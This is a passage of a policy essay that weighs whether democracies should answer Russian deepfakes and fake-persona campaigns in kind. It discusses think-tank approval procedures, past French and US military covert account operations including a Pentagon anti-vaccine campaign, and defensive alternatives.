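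The most direct link between a Russian operation and a reply in kind is in *Government Use Of Deepfakes*, which Byman (2024) wrote with Daniel Linna and V. S. Subrahmanian for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), another Washington think tank. They interviewed six people with senior experience in security or technology. A non-American military leader told them that "tit-for-tat countering may be OK". A technology executive favoured a policy of no first use, but thought it acceptable "to respond in kind to use by a bad guy". He said that defenders must then flood the internet, because one message isn't enough. The paper infers that both men would have accepted a large number of Ukrainian deepfakes of Vladimir Putin in response to the Zelensky video, presumably to deter more Russian ones.

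The Zelensky video is an awkward example for this argument. No one has established who made it, so Ukraine would have been retaliating on a suspicion. The video also failed even though Ukraine did not reply with deepfakes. It is also unclear why more fakes would deter a government that already makes them. The CSIS paper warns that fakes on that scale might poison the internet for billions of ordinary users.

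### From "Russia does it" to "we should"

Russia's use of a tool is a reason to study it, but a government should copy it only if it works on the people the government wants to reach and works better than the alternatives.

AI tools can certainly deceive people. CSIS's *Crossing the Deepfake Rubicon* describes an experiment in which people could no longer reliably tell AI-generated images, audio and video from real ones, so fakes can now be more convincing than the crude surrender video of 2022. It is much less certain that deceiving people also persuades them or changes what they do. Russia's fabricated stories have drawn attention, but nobody has shown that they changed votes or policy. Biddle notes that OpenAI found Russian, Chinese and Iranian operators using its tools in 2024, none with particular success.

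Some supporters have become more careful in their claims. One promoted AI as a multiplier for "influence at scale" in a 2025 book for special operations forces. In *What Teaching Cognitive Warfare Taught Me About Cognitive Warfare* (Small Wars Journal, 2026), the same writer still defends parts of the argument, but says questions from operators and officials forced them to be "more honest about what is known, what is speculation".

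Even a tool that worked for Russia might not work against it. Russian operators buy ads on Facebook and pay influencers on X, and a member of the US Congress is free to repeat their stories. Russia has blocked both platforms and controls its main television channels. American operators using fake personas would struggle to reach many Russians, and Russian politicians and broadcasters would have little reason to repeat their claims. An autocrat can also correctly dismiss a video as a foreign fake and use it to rally people against the West.

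Byman and colleagues mention an argument by the political scientists Henry Farrell, Abraham Newman and Jeremy Wallace that autocracies are vulnerable to bad information in their own way, because they lack the institutions that would correct it. If so, one convincing forgery aimed at the ruler or a few generals is more promising than thousands of invented citizens. The CSIS paper gives the example of an intelligence agency leaking to Putin a fake conversation in which two senior Russian security officials discuss something close to treason. This would be deception, but hardly an answer in kind to CopyCop or Storm-1516, which aim at the public.

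Supporters have a better case in countries such as Armenia, where the media are open enough for Russia and the West to compete for the same audience. Staying silent there does give Russia an advantage. But a democracy can compete under its own name, and a covert persona is worth the risk only if it does something that an honest message can't. It might reach people who distrust anything from Washington, but none of these sources reports a test of that.

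The other alternatives are at least as plausible as a deepfake. A former White House lawyer told the CSIS researchers that the United States should get ahead of Russian deepfakes and "punch down the story", and was willing to use cyber operations to stop Russia from making or spreading them. Such operations would be an offensive response that didn't require the United States to lie. Governments can also publish deepfakes labelled as such, to teach people how easy they are to make or to dramatise well-documented atrocities that nobody could film.

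### Approval case by case

Even people who accept some use of deepfakes worry that it would be hard to contain. The Brookings report nonetheless begins from the expectation that democracies will be tempted to use them. The United States reportedly risked public trust in vaccination by using a vaccination programme as cover to confirm that Osama bin Laden was living in a compound in Pakistan. A government willing to do that might also accept the risks of a deepfake.

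Byman and colleagues therefore proposed a Deepfakes Equities Process, modelled on the way the US government handles "zero-day" vulnerabilities, which are software flaws that the manufacturer doesn't yet know about. An intelligence agency may want to keep such a flaw secret and use it against an enemy, but ordinary Americans stay exposed until someone fixes it, so officials weigh both interests before deciding. Under the proposal, officials would also weigh competing interests before using deepfakes against high-value targets. The process would not license propaganda, because Byman and colleagues say democracies should not answer deepfake propaganda in kind.

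The CSIS paper turns this into a procedure with seven factors. In one of its hypothetical cases, which resembles Ukraine, Country R is about to invade a small neighbour and is preparing fake videos that show the neighbour's troops firing first. A Western government considers releasing its own fake, in which R's leader boasts that he makes such videos and easily fools his people.

- Efficacy: the leader can deny the video and blame foreign enemies. The government could instead publish what it knows about his plans.
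- Audience: the fake is for R's whole population, so it would probably spread to other countries, including the one that made it. The former White House lawyer's advice about any deepfake that "lots of eyeballs" will see was "don't go there".
- Harm: people who believe the video might protest and die in a crackdown, or the leader might feel threatened and escalate.
- Law: the video would probably count as lawful propaganda, unless the government meant it to coerce R. Experts disagree about whether a country that isn't itself the victim may take countermeasures for another.
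- Target: a fake of a national leader needs the highest level of approval, which in the United States means the president.
- Goal: this favours the video, because it answers R's own fakes and might help to prevent a war. But it may not make sense if R is likely to retaliate with more fakes or with force.
- Traceability: secret operations often leak, and better detection may expose the fake later. People would then have reason to doubt the government's genuine evidence about R's videos as well.

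Given these answers, the video should probably fail. The law permits it and its purpose is good, but it is likely to spread, it may not work, and the government has an honest alternative. The interviewees were most comfortable with a very different case, in which a drug company plants fake designs for hackers to steal. All but one were enthusiastic, partly because the fake would affect only someone who had already stolen it.

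For the United States, the paper recommends a White House working group with members from the Departments of Defense, Justice, State and Treasury and the intelligence director's office, plus someone from outside government, with a security clearance, to speak for the public. At first, the president would approve each use. This would be a change, because Tramazzo thinks existing law probably exempts deepfakes that support military campaigns from the covert action rules, which require a presidential finding.

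The procedure suits a single fake of a foreign leader, which officials can watch and discuss before anyone releases it, but not the system SOCOM asked for in 2025, in which AI agents would respond to audiences in real time. No committee could review every post, so it would have to approve whole categories in advance. The CSIS paper allows for that if deepfakes become common, and for the president to delegate approval to the defence secretary during a conflict. Both exceptions would loosen control while use was growing.

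## The argument for a line democracies do not cross

People who want democracies to refuse deepfakes and fake personas mainly argue that a democracy harms itself by using them, even when they work. Chris Meserole, who led the Brookings Institution's work on AI, told The Intercept in March 2023 that on disinformation "the Pentagon should not be fighting fire with fire". He wanted the United States to build support for shared ideas of truth, and thought deepfakes did the opposite by casting doubt on everything people see, real or not.

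Meserole is not an absolutist, though. Two months earlier, he, Byman and colleagues had proposed the Deepfakes Equities Process in a Brookings report. He also told The Intercept that if the military and intelligence agencies were going to use deepfakes against specific targets, they would need review and oversight.

### What deception costs a democracy

Rid makes the broadest argument in *What Is Disinformation?*, the introduction to his 2020 book *Active Measures*. He argues that a democracy depends on institutions that people trust to establish facts, such as courts, election authorities, scientists and investigative journalists. The losers of a close election accept the result only if they trust the count. Disinformation slowly erodes that trust, and Rid thinks it does so in the country that produces it as well as the one it targets. A large secret bureaucracy that deceives people for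 years will organise itself around deception and damage the legitimacy of public administration at home. He concludes that it is "impossible to excel at disinformation and at democracy" at the same time. An autocracy risks less because it doesn't rely on voters being able to check what it tells them.

Rid's own history counts against the strong version of this claim. He writes that in the 1950s the CIA was at least as good at such operations as the Soviet bloc, and the United States remained a democracy. He says American intelligence then withdrew almost completely after the Berlin Wall went up in 1961. *War by Other Means*, a review of his book in The American Scholar, questions whether the retreat was that complete. Byman and colleagues mention an operation that does not fit Rid's account, in which intelligence officials reportedly planted newspaper notices under the Soviet seal announcing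 celebrations of the invasion of Afghanistan. A democracy can evidently be good at disinformation for some time. Doing it for decades could plausibly cause lasting damage, but that is very hard to measure.

The argument from credibility is more concrete. When Washington says that the GRU supported CopyCop, outsiders have to take much of the evidence on trust. If they know that the United States also makes fakes, Russia can dismiss the next accusation as another fake, whether or not it is true. Russian state media tried something similar in 2022, after researchers found American fake accounts. RT's *US psy ops exposed* (2022) accused Washington of caring about getting caught rather than about morals. RT would have attacked the Pentagon anyway, but the researchers' discovery gave it a true story to use.

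Material made for foreigners can also reach a democracy's own citizens. American law and Pentagon policy generally forbid military propaganda aimed at Americans, but Biddle points out that this is hard to ensure on the internet. Byman and colleagues imagine a deepfake that discredits a dictator by making him appear to persecute a minority. Members of that minority living in the United States would fear for their relatives and might lobby the government about abuses that never happened. This hypothetical example shows why a ban on targeting Americans wouldn't be enough to protect them.

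Deepfakes also add to the liar's dividend, the advantage liars gain when they can dismiss real evidence as fake. If a real video showed Russian soldiers killing prisoners, Moscow could already call it a deepfake, but the denial would be more believable if Ukraine's allies were known to make deepfakes. How much more believable is uncertain, because everyone already knows that convincing fakes exist and that Russia makes them. Sam Gregory of Witness worries about the example a government sets. In an interview with Waite (2023), in *'Digital wildfire'*, he imagined citizens asking, "If the government can do it, why not us?"

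### When democracies used fake accounts

Western militaries and people linked to them have already tried covert personas, so there is some evidence of what happens. On 15 December 2020 Facebook removed 84 accounts, along with some pages, groups and Instagram accounts, that posed as local people in Mali, the Central African Republic and other African countries. *Removing Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior from France and Russia* (Gleicher and Agranovich, 2020) linked them to individuals associated with the French military, though Facebook did not blame the French state. AP's *Facebook removes French, Russian accounts active in Africa* reported that this was the company's first action against a network tied to people associated with a Western government.

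In the Central African Republic, the French operators were fighting a Russian network linked to Yevgeny Prigozhin, the founder of the Wagner mercenary group. Graphika and Stanford's *More-Troll Kombat* describes how the two sides posted in the same Facebook groups, befriended each other and correctly called each other fake. Both also supported false accusations with doctored evidence. When a Prigozhin company sponsored a children's cartoon in which a Russian bear rescues an African lion, the French side made its own cartoon about a drunken Russian manager and a troll who couldn't find the country on a map.

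The French attracted less attention than the Russians. Their main group on the Central African Republic, "Anti fake news Centrafrique", was set up through a fake account and had 34 followers, while the most popular Russian page about the country had 50,000. But the Russian operators relied on local people to write material and spent about $38,000 on advertising, so the gap may reflect effort more than any weakness peculiar to democracies. Graphika and Stanford object mainly that the French were spreading the behaviour they wanted to stop, and conclude that more covert operations are "not a solution".

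In July and August 2022, Twitter and Meta removed a set of accounts that promoted American interests in Central Asia, Afghanistan, Iran and the Arab world. *Unheard Voice* (2022), by Graphika and the Stanford Internet Observatory, covers almost five years of this activity. The operators invented news outlets and gave them fake staff, some with AI-generated faces. Many posts condemned Russia for killing civilians in Ukraine. One account spread a claim that the bodies of Afghan refugees were coming back from Iran with organs missing.

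The average tweet received 0.49 likes and 0.02 retweets. Two videos from the Central Asian outlets reached hundreds of thousands of views, but one was about an Uzbek farmer growing fruit in the desert. The two accounts with the most followers in the Twitter data openly declared a connection to the US military. In its *Third Quarterly Adversarial Threat Report* (2022), Meta traced the part of the network on its platforms to individuals associated with the US military and also announced that it had removed Doppelganger accounts. Meta reported that about 22,000 accounts had followed the American pages.

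The Pentagon then ordered its commands to account for their covert online work. In *Pentagon opens sweeping review of clandestine psychological operations*, Nakashima found officials divided. Some of the fake profiles had spread accurate information, such as American health officials' statements about where Covid came from, but the State Department objected to inventing grassroots support for American policy. One diplomat said that using adversaries' tactics "undermines our argument about who we are". A defence official replied that "ceding an entire domain to an adversary would be unwise", but asked for stronger rules. Malay Mail (2022) reported that Pentagon spokesman Pat Ryder neither confirmed nor denied that the accounts were military, but defended giving adversaries untrue information as a normal part of war.

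The worst case became public two years later, when Reuters' *Pentagon ran secret anti-vax campaign to undermine China during pandemic* (2024) revealed that the US military had used fake accounts from spring 2020 to mid-2021 to turn people against Chinese masks, tests and vaccines. Reuters found at least 300 accounts on X that matched former officials' descriptions of the military's operation in the Philippines. These accounts told Filipinos not to trust a vaccine from the country where the virus came from. In Central Asia and the Middle East, other accounts told Muslims that the vaccine contained pork gelatin, which its maker, Sinovac, denied. A senior officer involved said the military had wanted to "drag China through the mud" and had not considered public health.

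The accounts had tens of thousands of followers between them. Reuters could not determine how many people saw the posts or whether anyone died after refusing a vaccine because of them. Only 2.1 million of the 114 million Filipinos were fully vaccinated by June 2021, but a scandal over a dengue vaccine had already made many of them wary, and most of the country's doses had yet to arrive. The diplomatic damage is easier to document. The Philippine Senate opened an inquiry, and Reuters' *U.S. told Philippines it made ‘missteps’ in secret anti-vax propaganda effort* (2024) describes a document in which the Pentagon admitted to "some missteps".

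This operation was also an answer in kind. Chinese officials had suggested without evidence that an American service member brought the virus to Wuhan, and American commanders wanted to retaliate. At least six senior State Department officials objected. Before 2019 their objections might have stopped the operation, because the military needed embassy approval for psychological operations in peacetime. But in 2019 Defense Secretary Mark Esper signed a secret order that gave competition with China and Russia the same priority as active combat, which let commanders bypass the diplomats. This is a bad sign for case-by-case approval of deepfakes, because the United States already had an approval process and weakened it when the rivalry intensified.

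These campaigns used very little AI. The French and American networks had some AI-generated profile pictures, and Reuters describes no generative AI in the vaccine campaign. The campaigns are therefore evidence about fake identities, and only indirectly about deepfakes or personas run by language models. Supporters of answering in kind could argue that the operators ran them badly. The Pentagon's audit blamed its main contractor for sloppy concealment, and a modern language model could write better posts in Tagalog or Kyrgyz. Those improvements might have helped the accounts nobody read, but a more convincing vaccine campaign would have done more harm.

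The Pentagon's contractors now seem to rely less on fake people. In *Fewer Bots, More Ads*, DiResta (2026) identified seven linked news sites in several languages. General Dynamics Information Technology, the contractor that had handled the vaccine campaign, bought advertising to promote them. The first two sites examined carry a notice that the US government funds them but don't mention the military. The sites' posts on X drew more than 67 million views, almost certainly because someone paid to promote them. DiResta checked 42 promoted articles from the site for Latin America and found one major factual error, though the choice of stories was heavily slanted against China. View counts don't measure persuasion, but they show that an operation can reach people without invented personas. Most readers still couldn't tell who was paying. About two dozen of them asked Grok, X's chatbot, to check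 the site's claims, and none of the replies DiResta read identified the American funding.

### The defensive alternative

A government can respond without deceiving anyone by warning the public about a fake in advance and answering it quickly with the truth, as Ukraine did with the fake Zelensky video in March 2022. It can also name the people behind an operation, sanction them and press platforms to remove their accounts. Gregory warns that most fakes will be harder to rebut than the Zelensky video. Few governments or newsrooms have good detection tools, so he wants media files to carry a lasting record of how they were made and edited.

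Recorded Future wants governments, journalists and researchers to keep finding and publicly exposing CopyCop's sites. Democracies can also use AI without deceiving people. In *Artificial Intelligence and Foreign Information Manipulation*, a paper for a Helsinki-based European centre on hybrid threats, Hanhijärvi (2026) urges democracies to combine new technology, including AI, with conventional countermeasures.

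Operators can use exposure to advertise themselves, as the SDA did. Rid writes that spies on both sides of the Cold War learned that partial or delayed exposure can help the attacker. Dougan, the American behind CopyCop's sites, seems to enjoy the attention. After NewsGuard named him its "Disinformer of the Year" for 2024, the network registered a site called "News Guard Parody". This risk is a good reason to publish domains, payments and methods without exaggerating how many people an operation reached, but it doesn't justify making fakes, which would do nothing to solve the problem.

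Removals and sanctions have not stopped the operators either. Meta blocked Doppelganger's domains in 2022, and the contractors set up hundreds of new ones. Prigozhin's network in the Central African Republic lost most of its accounts in October 2019 and created more than 40 new accounts and pages between January and March 2020. CopyCop kept expanding after its first exposure in 2024. The operators lose time and money to such measures, but nobody has measured how much more they would have done otherwise.

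The United States has also dismantled much of its own defence against foreign influence operations. The State Department's Global Engagement Center, which tracked and countered foreign propaganda, shut in December 2024 after Congress failed to renew its authority. The Justice Department disbanded the FBI's Foreign Influence Task Force in February 2025. In April, Secretary of State Marco Rubio closed the Global Engagement Center's successor office, accusing it of censoring Americans. The Intercept noted that Rubio, as a senator in 2018, had called deepfakes "the next wave of attacks against America".

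Supporters of the democratic line can reply that a weak defence is a reason to repair it. A government that dismantles the offices exposing Russian operations hasn't shown that exposure fails. But the most serious gap in the defensive case is that even an excellent defence mainly protects a country's own public. It doesn't reach Russians, and it gives people in Mali or Armenia little to read besides Moscow's version of events.

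Open broadcasting and advertising could fill part of the gap, since the declared accounts in the 2022 data did better than the fake ones. But they face the same Russian blocks as covert personas. One of the sites DiResta found publishes anti-Kremlin material in Russian, but its Facebook ads targeted regions of Ukraine, not Russia. The United States has also been retreating from open broadcasting. In March 2025, President Trump ordered the agency that oversees Voice of America cut to the minimum the law allows.

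### Where the line would run

People who hold this position disagree about what a democracy should refuse to do. Graphika and Stanford reject covert influence operations, with or without AI. The diplomat who spoke of the "moral high ground" would generally rule out the tactics that adversaries use. Rid's argument is about large bureaucracies that deceive people for years, so it does not clearly apply to a single trick in battle.

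Byman and colleagues' presumption against use covers only deepfakes. Such a narrow rule would be easier to agree on, but it would miss a lot, including the vaccine campaign, which needed only fake accounts and ordinary pictures.

Another option is to draw the line at protecting civilians. After its review, the Pentagon restricted psychological operations that use "broad population messaging" and again required commanders to work closely with American diplomats in the countries concerned. Michael Lumpkin, a former head of the Global Engagement Center, would keep a narrow role for covert influence in support of military operations, with "intrusive oversight" by military and civilian leaders.

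In his Modern War Institute article, Tramazzo would allow deepfakes only in armed conflict. This may be the easiest line to defend in principle, because most people already accept ruses against enemy soldiers. It is harder to maintain in practice, because Esper's order treated rivalry with China and Russia like combat when the United States was at war with neither.
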